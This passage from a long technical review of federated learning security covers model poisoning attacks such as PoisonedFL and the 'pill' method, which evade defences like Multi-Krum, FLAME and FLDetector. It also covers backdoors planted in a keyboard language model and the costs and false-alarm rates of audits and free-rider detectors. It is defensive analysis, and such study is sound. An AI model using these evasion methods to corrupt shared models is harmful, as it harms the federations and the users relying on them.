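| Clipping (shortens long updates) | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum (keeps updates that lie close to others) | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
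| FLAME (drops suspicious clusters of models) | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |

Xie and colleagues gave five of the seven other attacks an advantage in this comparison by letting them see every honest client's update. One of the five was the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, described in the paper's 2019 abstract as evading all existing defences. It never raised the CIFAR-10 error by more than 3.3 points against these eight defences.

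The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* explains how PoisonedFL gets past defenses. On a dataset of shopping habits, Multi-Krum let in about 32% of the fake updates and FLAME about 44%, which was enough to corrupt the shared model because the updates all pushed it in the same direction. FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, classified every fake client as honest.

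Xie and colleagues also built detectors against their own attack. One flagged clients whose updates never changed direction, since honest clients' updates regularly do. It worked well until the attacker started reversing a small share of the parameters at random.

With 5% fake clients instead of 20%, PoisonedFL still broke most of the defences on CIFAR-10, but not Multi-Krum or FLAME. Xie and colleagues published the attack at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2025.

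### Poisoning a small part of the model

An attacker can also concentrate the harm in a few parameters. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some parameters matter far more than others. Earlier attacks change all parameters alike, which wastes effort on unimportant ones and makes the poisoned model easier to detect.

By concentrating its changes in a few parameters, the attacker can shift each one further without moving the fake further from the average. Shifting all 10 million parameters by half a σ puts the fake 1,581σ from the average. If the attacker leaves 99% of the parameters at the honest average, it can shift each of the remaining 100,000 by 5σ and the fake will be the same distance away. A server that checks only the total distance cannot tell the two fakes apart.

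Guo and colleagues' method first searches the model for a small group of important parameters, which they call the pill. It then applies an existing poisoning attack to the pill alone. Finally, it inserts the poisoned pill into an estimate of an honest update and adjusts the sizes of both parts so that the result looks less unusual.

They added this method to four existing attacks and tested them on three datasets, against plain averaging and eight defences. The error rate more than doubled on average and rose sevenfold in the most extreme case. According to the abstract, the improved attacks can bypass all eight defences, but according to the list of contributions, they bypass "almost all".

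The multiples are hard to interpret without the starting error rates. A sevenfold rise could take the error from 2% to 14%, which would be a nuisance, or from 10% to 70%, which would make the model useless.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on model poisoning assumes the attacker controls far too many clients. State-of-the-art attacks at the time assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients. For a keyboard like Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean controlling 250 million phones.

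Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, pay for access to a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly, by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

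They therefore set the realistic maximum at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million to buy. Their simulations of phone federations had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. With plain averaging, the model's accuracy was:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
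|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping habits | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That seems fair for data poisoning, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by about ten points on handwriting data and nine on shopping data. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a production system.

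The case for simple defences such as clipping is stronger. When the server used a robust combining rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

Rare attackers do less damage partly because the server seldom picks them. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a malicious one about once every 200 rounds. Updates from honest clients can undo much of the damage in between.

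This reasoning does not apply to backdoors, which *Back to the Drawing Board* does not test. The attacker in the Reddit experiment also controlled 0.01% of the clients and took part in about one round in 100. The planted word still appeared half the time, because the honest clients' training did little to overwrite it. However, that server used plain averaging, and clipping would have greatly weakened each of the attacker's submissions.

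Xie and colleagues challenge the cost estimate. Their attacker uses a laptop to run software that imitates Android phones, instead of hijacking real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that a production system can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. They say that a provider that cannot do so should fix this before deploying federated learning.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the server can tell a real phone from an imitation, which neither team tested. The fake-phone attack would also be hard to scale. About 35.5 million phones were available to train the Japanese Gboard model. An attacker would need almost 1.8 million fakes to match even 5% of them, and no laptop could run that many. On Google's newer system, where the phones no longer train, attackers can only poison the data.

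Hospital federations can be so small that a single dishonest member is a large share of the participants. In the four-centre Cancer AI Alliance, it would be 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely in federations of organisations. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in such federations, even with plain averaging.

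Xie and colleagues agree that verified institutions are harder to infiltrate or fake. Guo and colleagues report that their pill attack also works in federations of such institutions, but they assume the attacker already controls some members. A contract gives little protection against a hacked hospital or a dishonest employee.

The attacks in these papers all ran in simulation, and none of the papers documents an attack on a deployed federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument on what an attack would cost. As with free-riding, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack may go unnoticed.

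## What does it cost to audit every local model?

The obvious defence against both free-riders and poisoners is to check each local model before it enters the average. The cost depends mainly on what the auditor needs. Some audits use only the models the server has already received, while others need help from other clients or a full record of training.

Without any audit, the example federation sends 40 GB of models to its clients in each round and gets 40 GB back. Each of the 1,000 clients goes through its 600 examples five times, for a total of 3 million training passes. A training pass runs one example through the model, measures the error and works out how every parameter should change. A forward pass only runs the example through the model, which takes roughly a third of the computation.

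### Testing each model on held-out data

The simplest audit runs every local model on labelled examples that only the server holds. With 2,000 such examples, the server makes 2 million forward passes per round, which takes less than a quarter of the computation that the clients use for training. If each parameter is used in one multiplication per example, the audit requires 20 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in a few seconds. Image networks usually reuse their parameters many times per picture, so auditing them takes longer.

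This audit adds no traffic, because the server already has the models. In *VARS-FL*, Lakas and Ferrag (2026) use it in a simulated federation that learns to detect attacks on networks of connected devices. The server picks ten of 100 clients per round, tests each returned model on 110,407 examples, and scores the client by how much its model reduces the error. With a tiny network of 16,463 parameters, the tests take about 18 billion multiplications per round.

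With Lakas and Ferrag's settings, the audit needs nearly four times as much computation as the training it checks, although they call it modest by comparison. Ten clients each go through about 3,250 examples three times, which makes 97,500 training passes, equivalent to about 290,000 forward passes. The tests take 1.1 million forward passes. Lakas and Ferrag's claim would have been true with a test set of a few thousand examples.

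Their test set is also about a fifth the size of the whole training set. A server with that much labelled data could train a decent model alone. A server that coordinates training on data from phone keyboards or hospital records may have no suitable test data.

The scores can offset some of the work of auditing by reducing the number of training rounds. Lakas and Ferrag assume that all clients are honest and use the scores to choose which ones to invite again. With this method, the model reached 80% accuracy in 58 to 63 rounds. When the server picked clients at random, the model took 99 rounds in one run and didn't reach 80% within 100 rounds in the other two.

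The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. The server must see each local model individually to test it, so it cannot use ordinary secure aggregation. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can reconstruct training data from individual updates. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the many poisoning defences that need access to each client's gradients.

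### Comparing every pair of models

A server without test data can compare the local models with one another. This exposes, for example, free-riders that send identical fake models. Krum, a rule for combining updates, also uses the distances between them.

With 1,000 clients there are

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

pairs, and each comparison involves 10 million numbers. That makes about 5 trillion multiplications per round, which is actually less than the 20 trillion for testing the models on 2,000 examples. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, while the number of tests grows in proportion to it. On these assumptions, comparing all pairs becomes the more expensive method above about 4,000 clients per round.

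The server also needs more memory. It can compute a plain average by adding each model to a running total and then deleting that model, so it never has to store more than a few at once. Comparing all pairs requires it to keep all 40 GB until the last client has sent its model.

### Asking other clients to test the models

Clients have plenty of labelled data, which the server can ask them to use for testing. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients check the global model in every round. Each one measures how the error on every class has changed since the previous model, then compares this with the changes between earlier models. If the error on cars suddenly jumps, for example, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote against it, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

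The voters need a history of earlier models to do this. With models of about 10 MB and a history of 20, Andreina and colleagues estimate about 200 MB of extra traffic per voter, which compression could reduce to 20 MB. For the 40 MB model in the example federation, the uncompressed history would be 800 MB per voter, or 8 GB for all ten.

Because the voters test only the average, this method works with secure aggregation. But a rejection doesn't reveal who poisoned the model, and it wastes the work of every honest client in the round.

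To check each client, the server would have to send its local model to other clients for testing. If ten other clients test each of the 1,000 models, the server sends 10,000 copies, or 400 GB per round, which is ten times its normal broadcast. An average client downloads an extra 400 MB and runs ten models on its 600 examples, which adds 6,000 forward passes to training equivalent to about 9,000. The ten clients that receive each model might also be able to reconstruct the training data of the client that produced it.

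Some of the clients checking the models may be working for the attacker, so Choi and colleagues use enough checkers that most are honest. If *m* clients are malicious, the system tests each model on data from 2*m* + 1 clients, ignores the highest and lowest scores, and averages the rest. The tests run under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. Because nobody sees the local models, the test data or the scores, the system can exclude a bad update but can't identify who sent it.

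With 100 malicious clients among 1,000, each model needs 201 checkers, or 201,000 checks per round in total. If the number of clients doubles to 2,000 and the malicious share stays the same, each model needs 401 checkers, or 802,000 checks in total. The number of checks therefore grows with the square of the number of clients, not counting the work added by the cryptography.

Choi and colleagues tested their system on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, using attacks tailored to each defence. Accuracy after 500 rounds was about 73%, even though the malicious clients could choose any scores they liked when acting as checkers. Accuracy with four simpler checks was at most 29%. Testing models on other clients' data can clearly help a lot, but 100 clients is a small federation for a method whose overhead grows this way.

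### Repeating the training

A training audit requires much more from each client. In the example federation, a client takes 60 training steps per round and could save its model after each one. Sixty 40 MB copies total 2.4 GB per client, or 2.4 TB for all 1,000 clients. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, sending the full record takes 16 minutes, compared with 16 seconds for the usual 40 MB.

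To repeat the steps for every client, the auditor has to redo all 3 million training passes, so one organisation does as much computation as the whole federation did. Different processors also round numbers differently, so replaying an honest client's training may not give exactly the same result. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a careful cheat could exploit.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in *Blockchain Assisted Federated Learning for Enabling Network Edge Intelligence* (2023). Every client must upload its training records and original dataset in every round, and an audit platform checks them all. Su and colleagues say this causes "massive additional system overhead". They are well placed to judge, since Zhou, Feng and Niu worked on both papers.

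The scheme defeats the purpose of federated learning and is also a very inefficient way to collect data. If each client's 600 examples are small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10, they take up about 1.8 MB, or 1.8 GB across all 1,000 clients. An auditor that receives all of them could train one model on the combined data. The clients would then upload 1.8 GB in total, once, instead of 2.4 TB of records per round, and free-riders could not fake their training because the auditor would do all of it.

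A client could avoid most of the traffic by sending its data without the intermediate models. The auditor would start from the broadcast model, train on the same examples in the same order, and compare only the final result. But a privacy-conscious client cannot send its examples. Proofs of training are designed to reduce how much the auditor must repeat or see.

In the example federation, a training audit that repeats one client's training takes only about 4.5 times as much computation as a model audit that tests the client's model on 2,000 examples. Su and colleagues get a much larger ratio in a simulation with five clients. They assume that a model audit takes 100 to 200 processor cycles per model and a training audit takes 10,000 to 40,000 per example, so with 100 examples per client, the training audit takes 5,000 to 40,000 times as many cycles. This exaggerates the difference, because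 a processor could not read a large model in 200 cycles. The two audits differ much more in traffic and privacy.

### How the costs grow

The table gives the cost of each audit in one round of the example federation and how that cost changes when the number of clients doubles.

| Audit | Computation | Extra traffic | With twice as many clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server tests each model on 2,000 examples | 2 million forward passes | None | 2 times the cost |
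| Server compares all pairs | 499,500 comparisons of 10 million numbers | None | 4 times |
| Ten other clients test each model | 6 million forward passes | 400 GB | 2 times |
| Auditor collects records and repeats the training | 3 million training passes | 2.4 TB | 2 times |

The server can do the first two audits without extra traffic only if it already receives every model in readable form. If a separate company audits the models, the server has to forward all 40 GB. Some federations use regional servers that add up their clients' updates and pass on the totals. With ten regions, the central server receives only 400 MB per round, and auditing every client centrally would increase this a hundredfold. Under secure aggregation, the server receives a full-sized upload from each client but cannot read any of them individually, so an auditor would need either a second, readable copy or a cryptographic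 check.

All of these audits use far fewer resources when only a few organisations take part. For four hospitals with the same 40 MB model, the server would run 8,000 forward passes to test every model, or make six comparisons to cover all pairs. If each hospital tests the other three models, the traffic is 480 MB per round. The centres in the Cancer AI Alliance already hold back 30% of their records to test the merged model, so they have the data to test each other's models too. Full records of training would come to only 9.6 GB if each hospital took 60 steps, though hospitals with more data would take more steps.

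Model size matters as much as the number of clients. Sixty copies of Lakas and Ferrag's network take up about 4 MB. For a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 60 copies take up 840 GB per client. Organisations that fine-tune such models often train only a small set of added parameters, which makes the records far smaller.

### Keeping a log

Some systems store evidence during training and check it later. *RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the server stores each update with the client's identity, the time and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the update. In the other, each client also signs its update, and the system writes the hash and signature to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. This stops the server from quietly changing the record and the client from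 denying that it sent the update.

They measured the delay on a handwritten-digit task with 50 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. With plain averaging, an average round took:

| Audit | Time per round |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 ms |
| Server log | 50.0 ms |
| Blockchain | 136.7 ms |

The blockchain tripled the length of a 44-millisecond round, adding 92 milliseconds for 20 clients. Rounds on real phones take much longer than 44 milliseconds, so the added time is more informative than the multiple. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of clients, 1,000 clients would add about 4.6 seconds. That would hardly matter for the Japanese Gboard model, which took about 18 minutes per round on average. A ledger spread over many organisations could be considerably slower, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn that writing to the ledger may become the main bottleneck in larger federations.

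They also say that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The rate depends on whether the log keeps the updates themselves. A fingerprint and a signature take up about 100 bytes per update, or 50 MB for 1,000 clients over 500 rounds, while the updates take up 20 TB. Without the updates, the log proves that a client sent something, but nobody can examine what it was. *SMTFL* (2025), which encrypts and stores gradient data from training, lists encryption and storage among its overheads. If an auditor only wants a record of past performance, a few scores are enough. Lakas and Ferrag store the last five for each client, which is 500 numbers for 100 clients.

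Chowdhury and colleagues report that when 30% of clients were malicious, an auditor could identify 95% of them using the blockchain and 65% using the server log. The reason for the difference is unclear, because both records include the sender of every update, and a valid signature doesn't show whether the update is harmful. The auditor still has to judge the update itself in both systems.

Neither version stops an attack, because the auditor reads the log after training. A blockchain also places extra demands on networks, computing and storage, according to Cai's (2025) survey of federated learning systems that use one. To reduce delays, *Byzantine Resistant Secure Blockchained Federated Learning at the Edge* (2021) proposed sharing the heavy work of checking models among several verifiers. Clients then wait less, but the total computation stays the same, and every verifier needs copies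 of the models it checks.

### False alarms add up

Audits also flag some honest clients by mistake. If the error rate is 1%, auditing 1,000 honest clients every round produces ten false alarms per round, or 5,000 over 500 rounds. Somebody has to investigate these alarms, or the server will exclude honest clients.

For one honest client, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 audits is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

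if the errors are independent. A phone that takes part only twice has a 2% chance. A hospital that takes part in all 500 rounds is almost certain to be flagged at some point, with a probability above 99%. To keep that risk at 5%, the audit could wrongly flag an honest hospital only about once in 10,000 checks. Long-term partners are the easiest clients to audit, but they also accumulate the most false alarms.

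If the server excludes a client only after three alarms, the 39% risk over 50 audits falls to 1.4%. This works only if the errors are independent, and with non-IID data they probably aren't. The same 1% rate could mean that the audit flags the same ten clients with unusual data in every round and never flags the other 990. Waiting for three alarms wouldn't protect those ten clients, because they would all reach the limit by the third round.

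Accuracy tests are especially prone to this kind of error. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes how a useful update from a client with unusual data can lower accuracy on a shared test set. A server that rejects any update that lowers accuracy would therefore lose honest clients. The paper's method instead compares each client's effect on accuracy with the median effect in that round. This helps when most honest updates lower accuracy a little, as they might if each client has only two kinds of digits, but a client whose data is unusual even among its peers still stands out from the median.

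The value of an alarm also depends on how common cheats are. *SMTFL* reports correctly identifying over 97.3% of malicious clients. Suppose an audit catches 97% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. If ten of the 1,000 clients are cheating, it flags about ten cheats and ten honest clients per round, so about half the clients it flags are honest. If only 0.01% of clients are malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the realistic maximum for model poisoning, it flags about 100 honest clients for every malicious one.

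Andreina and colleagues measured false alarms for whole rounds instead of single clients. On CIFAR-10, with a history of 20 models, the ten voting clients wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of good global models. When only the server tested the models, on its own smaller share of the data, it rejected 11% to 19%. Over 500 rounds, that would mean discarding 10 to 15 good rounds with client voting, and 57 to 97 without it. Each discarded round in the example federation wastes 3 million training passes, so voting could easily be worth the extra traffic.

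### Harmful models that pass

Andreina and colleagues point out that the auditor can't test for a backdoor directly because it doesn't know which inputs trigger it. If the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, a test set of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including it. Even if it did, a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

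Voters can still detect some backdoors through their side effects. Andreina and colleagues ensured that no voter had images with the trigger, yet the voters usually detected the attack because planting the backdoor also changed the model's errors on ordinary images. The attacker could avoid such changes on its own data but could not check the effect on everyone else's. When attackers tried to avoid them this way on CIFAR-10, the clients and server together caught every attempt, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three data splits.

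The result depended heavily on the settings. On handwritten characters, the attack made the model misclassify an entire class, which should be much easier to detect than errors on a few cars photographed against striped backgrounds. The voters caught every attempt when they had a history of 20 models, but missed every attempt when they had a history of ten.

Several clients can also plant a backdoor together. Andreina and colleagues describe an attack in which each client trains its local model to respond to one part of a trigger, and the averaged model responds to the whole trigger. Tests of individual models are less likely to reveal this backdoor, so an auditor that checks every local model should still test the averaged model.

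Free-riders can also pass accuracy tests. A client can replay the last change in the global model, which improved the model one round earlier and may well improve it a little more. That client could easily score better than an honest one with unusual data. A training audit would expose the replay, because the client has no training steps to show.

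## Can the server spot cheats from the updates they send?

A free-rider that resubmits the last change in the global model can pass an accuracy test, and repeating every client's training takes too much computation. So researchers have looked for signs of cheating in the updates themselves, sometimes with a little extra information from the clients.

Most of these studies evaluate a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged clients that are cheats) and recall (the share of cheats that the detector flags).

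$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of cheats the detector flags, *FP* the number of honest clients it flags and *FN* the number of cheats it misses. A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. If ten of 1,000 clients are cheating, a detector that catches 97% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients scores only about 0.66, because about half of the clients it flags are honest.

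A server that flags every client scores 0.18 when 10% of clients cheat, 0.46 when 30% do and 0.57 when 40% do, so a detector should at least beat those scores.

### How unusual is the update?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. It learns the patterns that most inputs share, so it should rebuild an unusual update badly. Lin and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, including one free-rider that sent small random numbers. The autoencoder rebuilt the free-rider's update with the lowest error of all, probably because its numbers varied so little that they were easy to memorise.

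A more elaborate detector, DAGMM, did catch this free-rider. It also compares the direction of each update with that of its rebuilt version, fits a mixture of bell curves to the results, and scores how badly each client fits that mixture. But when the server applied only 30% of each average update, DAGMM missed a free-rider that replayed the last global change early in training. The replay then pointed the same way as honest updates but was much smaller.

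Lin and colleagues therefore added the standard deviation of each update's numbers to DAGMM and called the result STD-DAGMM. It detected the lone free-rider in every attack they tried. The standard deviation alone would not have been enough, because when the server applied the full average, the replayed update's standard deviation mostly overlapped with those of honest updates for the first ten rounds. When 20 free-riders added noise to their replays, no threshold completely separated them from the honest clients.

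It has done worse in larger tests. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) ran it on 100 clients with small colour photographs. Its F1 score was between 0.29 and 0.71 with ten free-riders, depending on the attack, and at most 0.05 with 40. It was also the slowest of the detectors they timed, at 16.6 seconds per round, compared with 0.2 seconds for simple statistics such as the length of the update.

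The autoencoder also takes a lot of memory. In their version, its first layer turns each update into 128 numbers, so for the example federation's 10 million parameters, that layer alone would need 1.28 billion weights, or about 5 GB.

### Which weights kept changing?

In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues looked at the training process instead of the finished update. A free-rider can make its final model look like everyone else's, but without data it doesn't know which weights training would have changed most often.

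Their measure, weight evolving frequency (WEF), uses the last-but-one layer of the model. The client keeps a table with one counter per weight, all starting at zero. After each local training step *s*, it calculates the average size of the changes in that layer, $\alpha_s$, and adds 1 to the counter of every weight that changed by more than the average:

$$F_{jk} \leftarrow F_{jk} + 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \left|w_{jk}^{(s)} - w_{jk}^{(s-1)}\right| > \alpha_s$$

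If four weights change by 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average change is 0.2 and only the first weight's counter goes up. After the 60 steps of the example federation, every counter is between 0 and 60. A fake table based only on an invented final model contains only 0s and 60s.

The table is small, with 2,752 entries for a model that Chen and colleagues trained on income data. But clients fill it in themselves, and the server can't check it against the training it is supposed to summarise.

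Their defence, WEF-Defense, adds up each client's tables over the rounds and compares the totals between clients. It then sends suspected free-riders a separate model, averaged only from their own uploads. Chen and colleagues claim that this works even when 90% of clients are free-riders. This may be partly because the server only has to separate the two groups, after which the free-riders receive only an average of their own fake updates.

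### What happens when free-riders start honestly?

WEF-Defense assumes that free-riders never train. Nakamura tested it with ten clients that all trained honestly for two rounds, then had three of them free-ride from the third round. When those three replayed the last change to the global model (the delta-weights attack) on IID MNIST, WEF-Defense had a mean F1 of 0.198. Flagging every client in every round would have scored about 0.45.

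The five runs behind that mean varied a lot. Their reported standard deviation is 0.271, which is what two runs at about 0.5 and three at zero would give.

Part of the problem is that the totals include the honest rounds. When Nakamura used only the current round's tables, F1 rose from 0.198 to 0.927 for replays with added noise but stayed at 0.198 for plain replays. The tables from plain replays are too similar to honest ones to be detected by comparing clients.

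WEF-Defense's flagging rule also causes errors, because it flags every client whose score is within a small margin of the highest and so always flags somebody. If the free-riders' scores don't stand out, the server flags an honest client instead. Even with a single free-rider that stands out clearly, the rule makes two mistakes in a 50-round run, one in each of the first two rounds, when every client is honest. Forty-eight correct flags and two wrong ones give an F1 of 0.980, the same as the current-round version scored in several of Nakamura's later tests.

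### Simulating the attack on the server

Nakamura's replacement, S2-WEF, exploits the fact that a replay uses information the server already has. The server subtracts the last two global models it broadcast and builds the table that a delta-weights free-rider would submit. It then measures how closely each client's table matches this simulated one:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_{\text{sim}})}{\lVert F_i - F_{\text{sim}} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

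The cosine in the numerator measures whether the two tables have the same pattern, and the distance in the denominator measures how far apart their counts are. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An exact replay has a distance of zero, so its score is very large.

Free-riders that just add noise to the global model don't match the simulation. S2-WEF therefore keeps the older deviation score, which measures how much a client's table differs from the others. The server combines the two scores as follows:

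1. It plots every client by its two scores, scaled around the median client.
2. It splits the clients into two groups. If the groups aren't clearly separate, it flags nobody.
3. Otherwise it treats the group further from the median as suspicious.
4. It flags that whole group if at least half of its members exceed a threshold on one of the two scores.

The server repeats this from scratch each round, so a client can't live off an honest start.

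The main experiments covered four datasets, IID and non-IID data, and five attacks, for a total of 40 settings. Each had ten clients, one of which began free-riding in round three. S2-WEF had a mean F1 of at least 0.90 in 39 settings. The older method, using only current-round tables, reached that score in 29, and ten of its 11 failures were against plain replays or the adaptive camouflage attack. On non-IID colour photographs, the older method's F1 was zero against both attacks, compared with 0.984 for S2-WEF.

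The only setting to score below 0.90 used non-IID income data and scored 0.861. In one of five runs, an honest client's table happened to resemble the simulated attack, and the server flagged it.

S2-WEF also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are free-riders. If most clients were free-riders, the median client would be one too, and the server would treat the honest clients as outliers. Nakamura tested the method on two datasets with free-riders using the adaptive camouflage attack, and F1 stayed above 0.95 as their share rose to 40%.

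I would be more worried by the results with no free-riders at all.

 

The server wrongly flagged 8.8% of honest clients per round on the income data and 9.7% on colour photographs, compared with less than 2% when one client was cheating. Over a 50-round run, an honest client would be flagged more than four times on average. This does little harm to the model, because a flagged client misses only that round's average. Accuracy changed by about one point at most. But a contract that expelled members after a few flags would soon expel honest ones.

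S2-WEF also lets the free-riders it catches keep receiving the global model, which is all they wanted. The server only leaves their uploads out of the average.

Nakamura describes an attack that might still work, in which a client studies its honest tables from the early rounds and learns to forge similar ones. The server could make this harder by choosing a different layer at random each time.

### Did real data leave a trace?

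Membership inference is a privacy attack that tests whether a model's training data included a particular example. Recasens and colleagues use it to test whether a client trained. In each round the server sends every client the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, and asks them to train on these after their own data. It then looks for traces of the canaries in each upload, in one of two ways:

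- The error test measures each local model's error on the canaries. A client that didn't train on them should have a higher error than the rest.
- The direction test calculates which way each canary would push the model, and does the same for similar examples that the server kept back. If a client's update agrees no better with the canaries than with the others, the server flags it.

FRIDA also includes two checks that need no canaries. Both use property inference to estimate the mix of labels in a client's data from changes in the model's last layer. The consistency check compares this estimate with the one from the previous round. The diversity check tests whether the estimate is a blend of the federation's overall mix and an even mix of all labels, as a free-rider's tends to be.

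The table gives F1 scores for 100 clients with IID colour photographs, where free-riders replayed the last global change with added noise.

| Detector | 10 free-riders | 20 free-riders | 40 free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries, direction test | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Canaries, error test | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Label mix, consistency | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Label mix, diversity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
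| Length of the update | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| STD-DAGMM | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Flagging everybody | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

With 40 free-riders, only the direction test still works well. Most of the others do about as well as flagging every client, or worse. The direction test checks each client separately, while the others flag clients that differ from the group.

The direction test is much weaker on non-IID data. With eight clients, one free-rider and colour photographs split very unevenly among the clients, its F1 score fell to 0.34. The diversity check did best in that setting, with an F1 of 0.66, and it scored 1.00 on a similar dataset with 100 labels instead of ten.

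A canary test also shows only that a client trained on the canaries. Recasens and colleagues tried a free-rider that trained on nothing else, and it passed the direction test but failed the error test. In the example federation, training three times on each of 100 canaries would take 300 training passes, on top of the 3,000 an honest client spends on its own data. The free-rider would still skip about 90% of the work.

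These checks rely on information that leaks from the updates, so protecting the updates weakens the checks. When honest clients added noise for differential privacy, F1 for both canary tests fell to 0.25 or less. The label-mix checks were robust to this noise against some attacks, but the diversity check scored only 0.16 to 0.39 against noisy replays. Recasens and colleagues nevertheless describe the label-mix checks as robust to the noise.

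### Clients that test each other

In *PASS*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) have the other clients do the testing. They call this a parameter audit, but unlike Su and colleagues' check of the same name, it examines only the submitted model. Each client receives everybody's updates from the previous round, measures the resulting models' accuracy on its own private data, and reports how they compare with the global model. The server averages the reports into a running score for each client and removes those that score too low. To protect their data, clients add noise to their updates and delete up to 90% of the entries before uploading them.

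Wang and colleagues report that, with ten honest clients and one to 20 free-riders, PASS removed every free-rider and about 20% of the honest clients. They also claim that it works when free-riders are the majority, with an F1 score of 87% to 89%.

These F1 scores aren't comparable with the others, because the numbers in the paper fit only if a "hit" is an honest client that the server keeps. If PASS removes the only free-rider and two of ten honest clients, the F1 score is 0.89 by that definition. It is 0.50 by the usual definition, where a hit is a caught free-rider.

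The claim about majorities is also shaky. In the tests used to choose the threshold, the chosen value caught only 40% of free-riders when 15 of 25 clients were free-riding. The researchers later fixed the share of deleted entries at 90% and report better results. More importantly, the server averages all the clients' reports, and a free-riding majority would write most of them. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* points out that this kind of testing depends on clients reporting truthfully.

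Every client also has to download every other client's update, which is 40 GB per client per round in the example federation. Deleting 90% of the entries in the updates could reduce this to about 4 GB, or 4 TB for all 1,000 clients. Wang and colleagues call the overhead acceptable, but they didn't measure it and simulated the federation on one machine.

### Poisoners that behave inconsistently

*FLDetector* (2022) aims at model poisoning by large numbers of clients. It assumes that an honest client's update changes predictably from one round to the next, because the client's data stays the same and only the global model moves. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one:

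$$\hat{\Delta}_k^{\,t} = \Delta_k^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_t$ is the server's estimate, based on past rounds, of how updates change when the model changes. A client's suspicion score is the average gap between its predicted and actual updates over a window of recent rounds. *FedSECA* (2024) uses a ten-round window in its version. The server then checks whether the scores fall into more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the one with the higher scores.

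Later tests found two weaknesses in FLDetector. According to *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it uses a single $H_t$ for all clients, which can't fit them all when their data differs widely. The averaging also makes a client that turns malicious late harder to detect, as accumulated counts do for a late free-rider in WEF-Defense. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector failed to identify malicious clients accurately in many cases, and attributed this to non-IID data.

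*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) uses the same idea but estimates a separate $H_t$ for each client. This addresses the first weakness, but it doesn't obviously help against PoisonedFL, which evaded the original FLDetector because its updates were designed to be consistent.

### Poisoners outside the main cluster

*FLAME* (2021) needs no record of past updates. The server measures the distances between all the local models and links close neighbours into larger and larger groups. It keeps the most evenly packed group that contains more than half of the models and discards the rest. FLAME also shortens long updates and adds noise to the average to weaken any backdoor that gets through.

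If most clients are honest and have similar data, this catches poisoned models that clearly differ from the rest. But up to 499 clients can fall outside the group, and an honest hospital with rare cases could easily be one of them. A poisoner that stays close to the average gets into the group, as many of PoisonedFL's fake clients did.

### Why one threshold can't catch both kinds of cheat

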